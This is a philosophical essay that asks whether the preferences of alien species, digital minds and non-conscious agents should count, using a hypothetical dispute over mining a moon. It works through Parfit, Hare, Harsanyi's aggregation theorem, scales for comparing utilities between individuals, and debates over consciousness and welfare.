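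A paperclip maximizer might also resist the argument at its first stage. It has every reason to be good at making paperclips, but it is hard to see why it should want to be good at satisfying whatever desires it happens to have. Because it now wants paperclips, it would prefer to fail at making thumbtacks if it later began to want those instead.

The moon is a difficult case even on Smith's own terms. Sabotaging the species' telescopes would interfere with its ability to learn about the world. Mining a moon that it only thinks about frustrates a desire, but that isn't obviously interference with its ability to act. If I buy the last ticket to a concert you wanted to hear, I frustrate your desire, but most people wouldn't say I had interfered with you. The miners also have desires, and satisfying the species' wish would require getting in their way. Smith's principle that people may live as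 they please until they impinge on others' freedom doesn't settle whether mining the moon impinges on the species' freedom or preventing it impinges on the miners'.

### What is worth wanting

Derek Parfit argued instead, in *On What Matters* (2011), that desires give no one a reason, not even the person who has them. On his view, reasons come from facts that make things worth wanting or worth doing. Someone who wants to avoid agony tomorrow has a reason to avoid it because of what agony is like, and she would still have that reason if she lacked the desire. Parfit thought any theory on which she would have no reason must be wrong.

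Muehlhauser asked why only human preferences should count. Parfit would answer that no preferences, human or alien, count in the sense of giving reasons directly. If Ruth has a reason to vote against the mine, her sympathy isn't what gives it to her, and Victor has the same reason. Parfit can also answer the Caligula case, since he never claimed that every coherent agent would be moved by the reasons it has. On his view, Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people and fails to respond to it, just as some people fail to respond to good evidence. An internalist will ask how we can tell that Caligula is the one failing to respond to reasons, and not us.

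Preferences can still matter indirectly, because satisfying them may be part of what makes a creature's life go well. Parfit, like Nagel, thought that others' well-being gives us reasons. But he didn't think that every satisfied wish makes a life better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines meeting a stranger whose disease doctors think is fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Long afterwards, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. Parfit found it implausible that this makes his own life go better.

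The moon species hasn't forgotten its wish, but the mine may leave its members no worse off than the stranger's death would have left Parfit. It would be different if they had devoted their lives for ten thousand years to keeping the moon as it was, steering comets out of its path. Mining it would then make their life's work a failure, and many people think that can be bad for someone who never hears of it. In that case, the reason not to mine would come from what happens to their lives, and it would depend on how much of those lives was at stake.

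### A wiser species as evidence

Preferences can also matter as evidence of value. Nagel allows in his Tanner Lectures that some interests may be evidence that their objects are valuable in themselves, apart from anyone's enjoyment of them, though he isn't sure any such values exist. If the species wants the moon intact because it has noticed something worth preserving, humans have a reason to preserve it too. That reason would come from the moon's own value, so it would remain even if the species died out.

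How strong the evidence is depends on the species. The species has to be answering the same question we are, and Yudkowsky would doubt that it is, since he thinks an alien's word for "right" may refer to a different standard. It also has to answer that question well. We trust a chess engine whose moves we don't understand because it keeps winning, but we have no comparable test for answers about what is worth wanting, and a species that is brilliant at physics may not be good at judging this. The visitors in Williams's story were much better than humans at keeping the peace, which is a good reason to listen to them about wars but a weaker reason to let them decide which human festivals deserve to survive. Their disagreement should move us most when they can point to a consideration we had missed and we can then see its force.

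We also have to ask how the species came by its values. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that natural selection has deeply influenced what human beings value. Someone who thinks that values hold independently of our attitudes can say that this influence was unrelated to the truth about value, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were anywhere near correct. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who detected the truth. Street thinks this is worse science than the simpler explanation that creatures who cared for their young and returned favours left more descendants.

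The same argument applies to aliens. The Babyeaters' reverence for eating their young has an obvious evolutionary explanation, so it tells us very little about whether eating the young is good. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that untouched landscapes matter in themselves. If they do, she would expect a wise species to want this moon intact with a probability of 60%; if they don't, 30%. Learning of its wish should then raise her 10% to about 18%:

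0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.18

Now suppose she learns that the species' ancestors navigated by the moon, so the species would have come to revere an unchanged moon whether or not landscapes matter. The two probabilities are then equal, and she should go back to 10%.

But evolution may also explain why Ruth started at 10%. Humans may be indifferent to barren landscapes because our ancestors found no food in them. If we would feel this indifference whether or not such landscapes had value, it is no evidence that they lack value, and Ruth shouldn't have started so low because of it. Evolutionary explanations therefore leave both species with less evidence and don't favour the human side.

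*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, a forum post, argues that simple reasoning can narrow down the values we should expect from civilisations that spread through space, and points to existing research on how aliens might evolve. Where such predictions succeed, we learn little about value from finding that an alien species shares our love of children, since selection would probably have produced it in both species. Agreement would be more striking if a species with a very different history had independently come to care about something that never helped either species to survive.

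Nagel thinks arguments like Street's prove less than people suppose. A physicist needs years of training to see a particle's track in a cloud chamber, but the particle is still part of the explanation of what she sees. He is also impressed that people often overcome their prejudices despite strong pressure to keep them, which suggests to him that they are discovering something. If he is right, the values that deserve most trust are the ones a species has reached against its own interest. The miners would have more reason to take the species' wish seriously if it had once planned to mine the moon, badly needed the ore, and decided after long argument to leave it in the ground.

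An intelligent alien species that saw nothing wrong with agony would threaten Parfit's view more than most. He hoped that people who knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully and were free of distorting influences would come to have similar beliefs about what matters, and he thought it would be a serious problem for his view if they didn't. When humans disagree, we can usually suspect that someone has made a mistake or has something to gain. But the alien species might meet all of these conditions and still disagree with us.

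## Counting every preference, and how to weigh them

Preference utilitarians count what each being wants, whether or not anyone else can see the point of it. They start from the idea that every species would still want something even if no two species agreed about what is worth wanting. On this view, the moon species' wish gives every director, including Victor, a direct reason to vote against the mine, and other people's wish for ornaments gives every director a reason to vote for it. What the board should do depends on how all these preferences add up.

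Muehlhauser's imagined machine would have needed a total of this kind, since it was to record what every creature in the galaxy wanted and how strongly. But calculating the total requires first deciding whose preferences to include and what units to measure them in, and different decisions that each seem fair can give opposite answers about the same moon.

### Taking every position in turn

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that counting preferences equally follows from the meaning of moral words. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* (1976), which appears in the collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he argues that anyone who makes a moral judgement is prescribing something for every situation exactly like this one, whichever position they occupy in it. If Mei says that the company ought to mine the moon, she must be willing to have it mined in a situation where she is a member of the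 species and has its desires instead of her own.

Hare borrows a device from the philosopher C. I. Lewis to deal with large numbers. Mei imagines that she will occupy every position, one after another in random order, including that of each buyer of ornaments and each member of the species. She has no reason to favour any position, so she chooses whatever best satisfies the desires she would have across all of them. Her actual desires count too, but only as those of one affected person among billions. Hare treats ideals in the same way: a fanatic may count his ideal as something he wants, but it gets no extra weight just because he is the one making the judgement.

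Hare wrote about each "man" affected, but nothing in the argument requires those affected to be human. He also asks whether the theory needs to mention desires at all, or only what people like and dislike. That matters for the moon case, because the species wants the moon left whole but will never experience anything it dislikes. Hare's own theory supports counting desires. Peter Singer defended preference utilitarianism for many years, but in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), written with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he moved to the older hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. On that view, the species' wish gives nobody a reason to spare the moon.

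Victor can escape Hare's argument by not making moral judgements. The economist John Harsanyi, who also defends equal counting, accepts something similar in his essay in the collection. He thinks Kant was wrong to believe that reason alone commands us to be moral. He thinks we can prove only conditional claims, such as what people should do if they want an impartial and sympathetic observer to approve of them.

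### Judging desires by other desires

Muehlhauser's phrase "all the reasons for action that exist" matches the vocabulary of desirism, a theory originated by the blogger Alonzo Fyfe. Muehlhauser was then preparing a podcast on the theory with Fyfe. In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012), Fyfe says that desires are the only reasons for action that exist. He argues from desires to morality roughly as follows.

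1. Someone who desires something has a motivating reason to bring it about.
2. Other people's desires can help or get in the way. A woman who wants to keep her bicycle has a reason to want her neighbours to dislike stealing.
3. Praise, blame, reward and punishment can strengthen or weaken many desires.
4. People therefore have reasons to use these tools on one another.
5. Good desires are the ones that people generally have many strong reasons to promote.

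Fyfe's theory therefore assesses desires, and it assesses acts by what a person with good desires would do. The difference from preference utilitarianism matters when a majority wants a minority to suffer. A critic argued that desirism implies that this desire is good, because it fulfils more desires than it thwarts. Fyfe replies in *A Desire to Thwart the Desires of a Minority* (2016) that the minority and their friends have reason to condemn it, and so does anyone who wants to live among people who dislike cruelty. The critic then accepted that his argument fails if the test is what would happen if everybody had the desire.

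But suppose the majority are always kind to one another, so nobody outside the minority has anything to fear. Fyfe thinks such people would be so unlike us that we should picture them as aliens on Proxima Centauri, and that we couldn't say what *they* should do until a science fiction author filled in the details. Humans would still have reasons to side with the minority, because we have reasons to promote an aversion to cruelty among ourselves.

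Desirism could help the moon species in a similar way. People who dislike overriding others' wishes make better neighbours, so humans have reasons to encourage this attitude in one another. Miners who had it might leave the moon alone. But these reasons come from what humans gain by living among considerate people, so they would disappear if humans could learn to be considerate to one another and ruthless to aliens. Fyfe could make the theory more impartial by counting the species' desires when he decides which human desires are good. But the species can't praise or blame any human, so counting its desires wouldn't give Victor a motive to care about them.

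### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

The most famous argument for adding up preferences is a theorem from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It uses numbers based on choices between gambles. Suppose a woman most wants the whole moon mined, which scores 1, and least wants it left alone, which scores 0. If she finds mining half of it exactly as good as a coin toss between the other two outcomes, half scores 0.5. If she would give up half only for at least a 70% chance of the whole, half scores 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways has a scale like this, which economists call a utility function.

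Harsanyi makes three assumptions:

- Every individual's preferences between gambles are consistent in these ways.
- So are the moral preferences of the person who judges between outcomes.
- If at least one individual prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the judge morally prefers A.

It follows that the judge must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

Here *uᵢ* is the utility of individual *i*, and *wᵢ* is a positive number that says how much *i*'s utility counts.

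The judge has to use a sum because of how utilities behave in gambles. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each individual a utility halfway between their utilities in those outcomes, and W for the toss must also be halfway between its values for the two outcomes. Multiplying utilities doesn't meet this requirement. If one outcome gives two people utilities of 1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 1, the product is 0 in both cases, so it should also be 0 for a toss between them, but it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

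The economist Peter Diamond objected that this leaves out fairness. If two species want the same moon equally and only one can have it, W is the same whether we give it to one outright or toss a coin. Most people would think the coin toss fairer. Harsanyi's supporters can reply that if the species want fair treatment, their utilities already include that desire.

None of this depends on anyone's species, but the theorem shows only that the weights are positive. If we multiply all of an alien's utilities by 100, we describe the same preferences, because the alien would still make the same choices. Harsanyi adds a fourth assumption, that the judge treats individuals equally, which makes the weights equal. But equal weights are uninformative until we know that one unit of alien utility is as large as one unit of human utility. Harsanyi (2008) says in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that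 we can't add different people's utilities unless they are in the same units.

### Preferences based on mistakes

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi counts *informed* preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for the wrong medicine, but at a deeper level he wants the medicine that works. Suppose the species wants the moon left alone only because it believes that its ancestors live there. Harsanyi wouldn't count that wish as it stands. He also leaves out preferences that aren't really a person's own, such as a compulsive hand-washer's urge to keep washing.

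Harsanyi's test for genuine preferences is hard to apply to minds unlike ours. A paperclip maximizer may look like a compulsive hand-washer, but washing frustrates the hand-washer's other preferences, and the maximizer has no others. By that test, its preference for paperclips is fully genuine.

Harsanyi counts preferences rather than happiness because, he says, people want real success and real love, not an illusion of them, even if the illusion would feel exactly the same. If he is right, the species' wish still counts even though it doesn't know about the mine.

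### Possible minds and manufactured ones

Counting every mind that could exist, which might seem the most impartial approach, can make all outcomes equally good. For any mind with utility function U, there could be another with the function −U, which ranks all outcomes in the opposite order. If an intact moon scores 3 for one of them, it scores −3 for the other. If we pair off all possible minds in this way, every outcome gets a total of zero. There are infinitely many possible minds, so we could group them differently and get a different total, but we would need a reason to prefer that grouping.

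Giving more weight to minds with simple aims would do little to stop opposite preferences from cancelling out, because wanting as few paperclips as possible is about as simple as wanting as many as possible. Giving more weight to minds that are likely to evolve would avoid this problem, since evolution produces far more creatures that want to live than creatures that want to die. But it is odd to care how likely a mind is to exist if we don't care whether it exists.

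If we count only minds that exist or will exist, people can change the total by creating more of them. Suppose ten billion humans want to mine the moon, eleven billion aliens want it left alone, and all their preferences are equally strong. The mining company then makes two billion copies of a program that wants the moon mined. Assuming the program's preferences count, which they may not if it isn't conscious, twelve billion preferences now favor mining and eleven billion oppose it.

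Hare and Harsanyi would disagree about whether creating these copies makes things better, because Hare adds up utilities while Harsanyi averages them. Suppose each being's favourite outcome scores 1 and its least favourite 0. Before the copies exist, leaving the moon alone satisfies eleven billion of the twenty-one billion beings, an average of 0.524. Making two billion copies and mining the moon satisfies twelve billion of twenty-three billion, so the total rises but the average falls slightly, to 0.522. With three billion copies, the average would rise too, to 0.542. Once the copies exist, both methods favour mining.

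These results also depend on where we put zero. If everyone's scores were one point lower, each extra mind could lower the total but never raise it. The choice of zero doesn't matter for a fixed population, because moving someone's zero changes every outcome's total by the same amount.

One objection to discarding the copies like stuffed ballots is that, unlike ballots, they want the moon mined as much as anyone does, and they aren't to blame for the company's motives. Harsanyi has a better answer than discarding them, because he is a rule utilitarian, who judges rules by what would happen if people knew about them and followed them. If everyone knew that copies counted in full, every species would have an incentive to make as many as it could, and they would all waste resources competing. That is a good reason to forbid making minds in order to win disputes, but it doesn't tell us what to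 do about copies that someone has already made.

### Excluding sadists and Babyeaters

Suppose a million sadists each have a preference of strength 1 to see a stranger tormented, and the stranger has a preference of strength 1,000 to be left alone. If every preference counts, the sadists' preferences outweigh his by a thousand to one. Harsanyi avoids this result by excluding "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the sum. He says that a sadist still belongs to the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it.

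Critics object that this brings in a moral standard from outside. Preference utilitarianism was supposed to derive what is right from what people want, but Harsanyi has to decide which wants are decent before he starts adding. He would reply that the whole theory is based on goodwill towards individuals, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the theory depends on goodwill and not on preferences alone. Harsanyi also admits he has no general test. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, says Nelson never gave a clear criterion for it, and leaves the problem for later.

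The Babyeaters show why a criterion matters. They love the children they eat and don't act out of malice, so nothing on Harsanyi's list excludes their wish to eat them. We could exclude every wish that can't come true without frustrating somebody else's, but that would also exclude the miners' wish and the moon species'. A narrower rule would exclude only wishes *for* another being to suffer or be frustrated. This would exclude the sadists' wishes but not the Babyeaters', because the Babyeaters would be happy for the children not to mind being eaten.

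If we count the Babyeaters' wish to eat their children, the children's preferences have to outweigh it. They probably would, because the children far outnumber the adults who eat them. But many people will think the children would be in the right even if a trillion adults wanted to eat them. Hare says it is illegitimate to use fantastic cases against utilitarianism. He was discussing whether utilitarianism might favour extreme inequality in societies like ours, where an appeal to realistic cases makes sense. That appeal is less help with other species, whose wants may well be fantastic by our standards.

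Counting pleasure instead of preferences wouldn't solve the problem, since sadists enjoy what they do. As *The Distinction Between Criterion and Decision Procedure* (2009) points out, repugnant desires cause trouble for any theory that gives value to pleasure, including some that aren't utilitarian.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, thinks pure preference utilitarianism fails because of possible people, paperclip maximizers and especially sadists. But he still gives other beings' preferences weight of their own. If aliens don't want us to kill them, he says, that is in itself a *pro tanto* reason not to. Someone who agrees with him can count the moon species' wish directly without accepting that a large enough crowd of sadists would have a claim to their victim.

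### One moon and two scales

Suppose we have agreed whose preferences to count, and we have three options: mine the whole moon, mine half of it, or leave it alone. Each human scores these options 1, 0.5 and 0. Each alien wants the whole moon intact and thinks mining half is as bad as mining all of it, so it scores them 0, 0 and 1. There are ten billion humans and eleven billion aliens.

We still need a common unit. One proposal is to give everyone's scores the same range, so that the difference between a being's best and worst options always counts as 1. Another is to give everyone's scores the same standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The human scores average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of √((0.25 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 3), or about 0.408. The alien scores average a third and have a standard deviation of about 0.471. We divide each being's scores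 by their standard deviation, so a human's 1 becomes about 2.45 and an alien's 1 becomes about 2.12.

| Totals in billions | Mine it all | Mine half | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Equal standard deviations | 24.5 | 12.2 | 23.3 |

We should leave the moon alone if we equalise the ranges of everyone's scores, but mine it if we equalise the standard deviations, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The result changes because all of an alien's scores are at the extremes, while one of a human's is in the middle. The alien's scores therefore have the larger standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks them more.

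Equalising ranges is simple and makes moving from worst to best count the same for everyone, but it ignores the options in between. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended equalising variance, the square of the standard deviation, as a way to give everyone an equal say. For example, suppose that in a vote on a hundred options, Anna likes fifty and dislikes fifty, while Ben likes ninety-nine and dislikes one. If liked options score 1 and disliked options score 0, Anna's standard deviation is 0.5 and Ben's is about 0.1. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation makes the gap between liked and disliked options 2 for Anna and about 10 for Ben. This seems fair, because Anna has spread her influence over many questions while Ben has saved his for the one that matters to him.

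Equal standard deviations have a drawback, which is that an option nobody is going to choose can decide the result. Suppose an engineer finds that mining half the moon is impossible. With only two options left, everyone's standard deviation is 0.5, and the totals are 20 for mining and 22 for leaving the moon alone. Removing the compromise, which had come last, has changed the winner from mining to leaving the moon alone.

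Equal ranges have a similar fault, because adding a terrible option to the list can take away nearly all the weight of a preference about the other options. Suppose we add the option of destroying the aliens' home planet, which the aliens think is a hundred times worse than losing the moon. An alien now scores that at 0, either kind of mining at 0.99 and an intact moon at 1. If the humans care only about ore and score the new option at 0, mining the moon gets 20.89 (10 from the humans and 10.89 from the aliens), while leaving it alone still gets 11.

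We could prevent this by scoring every outcome that could ever occur, not only those under consideration. But then we would have to decide which outcomes to list and, if we use standard deviations, how many of each kind to include.

Both scales also assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. If the humans would mildly enjoy some ornaments, and the aliens have devoted their lives to guarding the moon, the scales give both preferences the same range. Elections likewise count the votes of bored and desperate voters equally. This may be the best we can do when we know nothing about how much anyone cares, but it would be much better to find out.

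### Looking for a common unit

Harsanyi thinks we can often compare one person's utility with another's. If he has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, he works out which of his friends would enjoy it most by imagining himself with each friend's tastes and upbringing. He assumes that once we allow for such differences, people react to things in much the same way. More formally, a single function, V, gives any person's utility from their circumstances and the psychological traits that make them different from others. V is the same for everyone because the same psychological laws apply to everyone.

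Nobody can test this assumption directly. Harsanyi answers that we rely on the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all, so it would be illogical to accept it there and reject it when we compare how much they enjoy their dinner. This reply is strong for human beings, who have similar brains. But an alien's mind may follow different laws, in which case there is no shared V. Harsanyi admits that we make mistakes even about people from other cultures, and that he might never be able to tell whether the admirers of some obscure abstract art really enjoyed it. He thought that few important decisions depend on comparisons as hard as that, but a decision about another species' moon would.

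In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng measures happiness in units of the smallest increase a being can notice, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If a human can distinguish a hundred steps between misery and bliss and an alien can distinguish a thousand, the alien's whole range counts ten times as much. James Mirrlees, in another essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, calls Edgeworth's idea ingenious but doesn't accept it. The alien may just have a finer sense of its own moods, as some people have a finer sense of pitch. The moon species will notice nothing when the mine opens, so its wish has no weight on this scale.

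The risks a being would take might also indicate how strong its preferences are. Harsanyi says that if a man risked his life to escape from a government that kept him out of university, we can be fairly sure that he cares a great deal about education. Perhaps we could use a being's own survival as the unit. A member of the moon species who would accept a 10% risk of death to save the moon would give the moon a tenth of the weight it gives its life. But survival may matter more to some beings than to others. An insect-like creature that hardly minds dying might accept a 90% risk of death for a warmer nest. On this scale, its nest would matter nearly as much as a human life, because its own life matters so little to it.

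Sometimes we can decide without an exact unit for comparing preferences. In the example of the three options, leaving the moon alone beats mining it if the typical alien's preference is at least about 91% (ten elevenths) as strong as the typical human's. Setting the ranges equal makes the figure 100%, and setting the standard deviations equal makes it 87%, so the two methods disagree about whether mining is better. If the humans wanted only ornaments and the aliens' way of life depended on the moon, few people would put the figure anywhere near as low as 91%, so we could leave the moon alone without knowing it exactly.

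### One vote per species, and giants

We might try to avoid comparing individuals by giving each species the same total weight. A species would then gain nothing by copying its members. In the example, equal ranges would produce a tie between mining the moon and leaving it alone. In Muehlhauser's galaxy, humanity and the other five species would each have one vote.

If each species gets one vote, as each country does in the United Nations General Assembly, individuals in smaller species have more weight. If one species has ten members and another has ten billion, each member of the smaller species counts a billion times as much. That is hard to justify to a member of the larger species who wants the same thing just as badly. A species could also gain votes by dividing into two, which might be easy for one that designs its own descendants. Equal votes for species may be a sensible rule for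 a treaty between species that don't trust one another, but they give up the idea that individuals count equally.

Counting individuals leads to a different problem if some of them have far stronger preferences than ours. Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that gets so much more out of everything than we do that utilitarians would have to give it whatever it wanted. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could be like this, and call such minds super-beneficiaries. If each digital mind's preferences were a million times as strong as a human's, ten thousand of these minds would count for as much as ten billion people.

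A machine can't become a super-beneficiary just by using bigger numbers, because multiplying its utility function by a million wouldn't change its behavior. We would need other evidence that it cared more, such as more intense feelings. If we scale every being's preferences to the same range or standard deviation, none can outweigh a human just by caring more about everything. But this protects us by assuming that no one could care more about everything than we do. We wouldn't accept that assumption if we were the ones who cared more, for example in a dispute with creatures whose strongest desire was like our mild wish for a biscuit. Strength may also not be all that matters, since the man in Scanlon's example wanted a monument more than food and yet seemed to have a weaker claim to the monument than to food.

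### If others would take our place

If everyone's preferences count equally, human extinction may also matter less than most people think. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, the forum post about "planetism", starts from Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought that losing the last 1% would be a greater loss than losing the first 99%, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. According to the post, if intelligent species are common, another one will settle the part of the galaxy that we would have settled. If its members count as much as we do, the long-run loss from our extinction is only the difference in value between our future and theirs.

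The post concludes that humanity should then take bigger gambles. Suppose our future would be worth 1,000 and our replacements' would be worth 950. A new technology has a 90% chance of raising ours to 1,050 and a 10% chance of killing us all. If nobody would replace us, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1,050 = 945, so we should refuse it. If somebody would, the gamble is worth 945 + 0.1 × 950 = 1,040, so we should accept it, unless the harm of killing everyone now alive outweighs that gain.

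Readers of the post raised several objections. William Kiely thought that before any aliens arrived, humans could achieve vastly more within our own solar system than they have so far, so the last 1% would still matter most. Others pointed out that an AI that destroyed humanity might destroy the aliens too. David Mathers suggested that humans are more likely than aliens to produce what humans find valuable. That is a good reply for someone who wants the future to contain particular things, such as friendship or music, but it doesn't help a preference utilitarian, who counts a satisfied alien as much as a satisfied human, whatever the alien wants.

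Preference utilitarians have to count the wishes of people alive now. Nearly all of them want to live, and many also want their grandchildren, their languages and humanity itself to survive them. But other preferences can outweigh those wishes. Carlsmith observes that utilitarians with enough power would have a reason to kill everyone and use our atoms for whatever produces the most pleasure. The same is true if they add up satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. If the resources that support one human could support a thousand simple minds, each with one strong wish that is easy to grant, replacing us with those minds would increase the total.

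A preference utilitarian can resist this by denying that it is good to create a new preference just to satisfy it. Replacing humanity would then frustrate the preferences of billions of people without satisfying any that would otherwise have gone unsatisfied. But the same principle removes Parfit's reason for thinking the last 1% so important, because the absence of future generations would no longer count as a loss. Human survival would matter only as much as beings who exist anyway want it, and if an alien species wanted us gone, that preference would count against our survival.

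## Whether a mind must be conscious for its preferences to count

Someone who replaced humanity with a thousand times as many simple minds, in order to satisfy more preferences, would have made a terrible mistake if those minds felt nothing and unfelt preferences don't count. The same doubt arises about the species that wants its moon left alone, because we have not yet said what its inner life is like. It could be any of these:

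- A *feeling* species has pleasures and pains, as humans do.
- *Vulcans*, in the philosopher David Chalmers's sense of the word, are conscious but have no positive or negative feelings of any kind. They see, hear and think without ever enjoying or minding anything.
- *Planners*, as we can call them, have no experience at all. They form aims, work out how to achieve them and resist interference, but there is nothing it is like to be one.

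All three could ask for the moon to stay intact in the same words, and could go to the same trouble to protect it.

### When nobody feels the loss

If the species has feelings, almost everyone will agree that torturing its members would be wrong. It doesn't follow that their wish about the moon counts, and hedonists, who count only pleasure and suffering, think that wish doesn't count.

The usual reply to hedonism, which Harsanyi gave, is that people want real love and success, not an illusion that feels the same. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone the experience of any life she liked while she floated in a tank. In another example, a woman's loving friends are really actors. Her brother pays them until she dies, and she never finds out, but most people would much rather have real friends. A hedonist can answer that we dislike deception because it usually ends in misery,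 and that the dislike persists even when an example rules the misery out. That may be part of the explanation, but many people still prefer the real friends after thinking about it.

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a view that takes this reply much further. In its simplest form, the theory holds that getting what we want is good for us in itself and that not getting it is bad for us. The stronger the desire, the worse its frustration is for us. This is so even if we never notice the frustration, so the mine would harm every member of the species who wants the moon intact. Desire theorists agree less about whether it matters how long someone has had a desire, so a wish the species has held for ten thousand years might count for no more than an equally strong one it formed last year.

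The fact that people reasonably care about things they will never experience supports this theory less than it seems to. A dying mother wants her children to be safe for their own sake, and if they come to harm after her death, the harm is mainly theirs. The moon has no welfare, so if leaving it alone is good for anyone, it must be good for the aliens. That makes the woman with the false friends a better guide than the mother. But her case concerns her own life, and it is hard to say how much a distant moon is part of anyone's life.

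Anyone who counts an unfelt loss also has to explain why consciousness should matter. When the drills start, nothing changes in the experience of the feeling species, or in that of the planners, who have none. Hedonists can say that neither loss counts. Willem van der Deijl argues that unless experiences are the only things that are good or bad for anyone, we cannot explain why unconscious beings have no welfare. Because of Nozick's experience machine, Declan Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, rejects the view that only experiences are good or bad for anyone. He looks for an explanation that lets unfelt losses count for some beings and not for others.

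### Vulcans

Chalmers took the name from *Star Trek*, but his Vulcans are more extreme than Spock, who has some feelings. They are also unlike people with severe depression, who feel less pleasure than others but are still capable of it. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers says that it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill a whole planet of Vulcans to save one ordinary human. He concludes that every conscious being has moral status, by which he means that it has a welfare we need to take into account. Vulcans might want to advance science or raise a family, although they would take no pleasure in succeeding. Since he also thinks that what a conscious creature values has value, he can count their wish about the moon.

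Smithies shares Chalmers's reaction to the commuter but doesn't think it shows that Vulcans have moral status. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save an hour, even though nothing is good or bad *for* a rainforest. Things without welfare can still matter because of what they mean to beings that have it.

This is less convincing if nobody else knows that the Vulcan exists. A commuter who killed it would still seem to have done something terrible to *it*, especially if it had asked him to stop. Smithies would have to say this impression is misleading, and it might be, because it is very hard to imagine someone asking to live without also imagining that they are afraid.

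Smithies has a stronger argument against the claim that consciousness is enough by itself. He imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor having sensations and thoughts. It can notice that something is red, but it doesn't care whether red things are nearby or whether it goes on existing. Bringing it red things wouldn't do it a favour, and it is hard to see how killing it would be bad for it. Chalmers could say that death deprives the Blob of consciousness, which is valuable. Smithies replies that something can be valuable without being good for the one who has it, and he thinks knowledge of random trivia may be an example. He adds that he wouldn't prefer hearing one tune repeat for ever to being in a permanent coma. Other people might prefer the tune, but then it would be good for them partly because they wanted it.

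Unlike the Blob, Vulcans want many things. If Vulcans have a welfare and the Blob doesn't, it must be because Vulcans have wants. But planners have wants too, at least in the sense that they pursue aims. Vulcans have only bare consciousness in addition, and that isn't enough to give the Blob a welfare. So it can look arbitrary for Chalmers to include Vulcans and leave out planners.

Chalmers's supporters can answer that a being needs both consciousness and desires. Consciousness means that there is somebody there, and desires give that somebody a stake in what happens. On this view, consciousness can be necessary even though it is not enough on its own. This seems to me the best defence of counting Vulcans, but it assumes that Vulcans want things in the way that matters, which Smithies denies.

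### Radios

Smithies's argument uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He isn't interested in music or news, gets no pleasure from turning radios on, and feels no attraction to doing so. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. A being has a welfare only if it desires some things for their own sake. Otherwise, like the Blob, it would be indifferent to its own good.
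2. Desiring something for its own sake gives a being some reason to pursue it.
3. The man's urge gives him no reason to turn on radios, even when it would cost him nothing.
4. An urge to bring something about is therefore not a desire of the kind that matters.
5. What the man lacks is any tendency to feel attracted to radios being on. Such a feeling presents its object as worth having, and so gives him a reason.
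6. Vulcans and planners never feel attracted to anything, so they have no desires of this kind and nothing is good or bad for them.

This is a reply to van der Deijl. A desire counts only if it belongs to a being that tends to feel drawn to what it desires, but the being needn't feel anything when the desire is satisfied or frustrated. The argument therefore allows that a mine could make the feeling species worse off even if the species never hears about it. The miners need to know whether the aliens can feel drawn to an untouched moon.

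The example is persuasive partly because the man's urge has so little to do with the rest of his life. Suppose instead that a Vulcan has compared this moon with a hundred others, has given up a rich source of fuel to protect it, and would change its mind if it learned that the moon was about to break apart. It is much less obvious that this Vulcan has no reason to want the moon intact. Smithies could reply that we have only added beliefs about the moon's value, and that a belief can pass on a reason but can't create one. But he accepts that feeling like doing a handstand is a good reason to do one. On his view, a passing urge gives someone a reason if she feels attracted to the idea, while the Vulcan's lifelong commitment gives it none. Many people will think that the commitment, not the urge, provides a reason.

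### Planners

Chalmers has no such sympathy for beings without experience. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the driver turns it towards five *zombies*, which function just like conscious beings but experience nothing. He would turn it. He is even tempted to sacrifice a planet of zombies for one conscious chicken, though he wavers.

The case against counting the preferences of planners that aren't conscious is that they have no point of view from which things could go well or badly. If having an aim were enough, we would also have to worry about chess programs, which try to win and protect their pieces, yet nobody thinks it is unkind to switch one off in the middle of a game.

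Shelly Kagan disagrees. In *How to Count Animals* (2019), he argues that agency can be enough for moral standing without sentience, the capacity to feel. Someone who accepts this can still ignore the chess program, which has no aims or plans beyond the game. Suppose the planners keep archives going back thousands of years, argue about whether protecting the moon is worth the effort, and ask visitors not to touch it. An explorer who wanted stone for a wall might hesitate to knock down the archives even if she was sure that none of the planners had ever felt anything.

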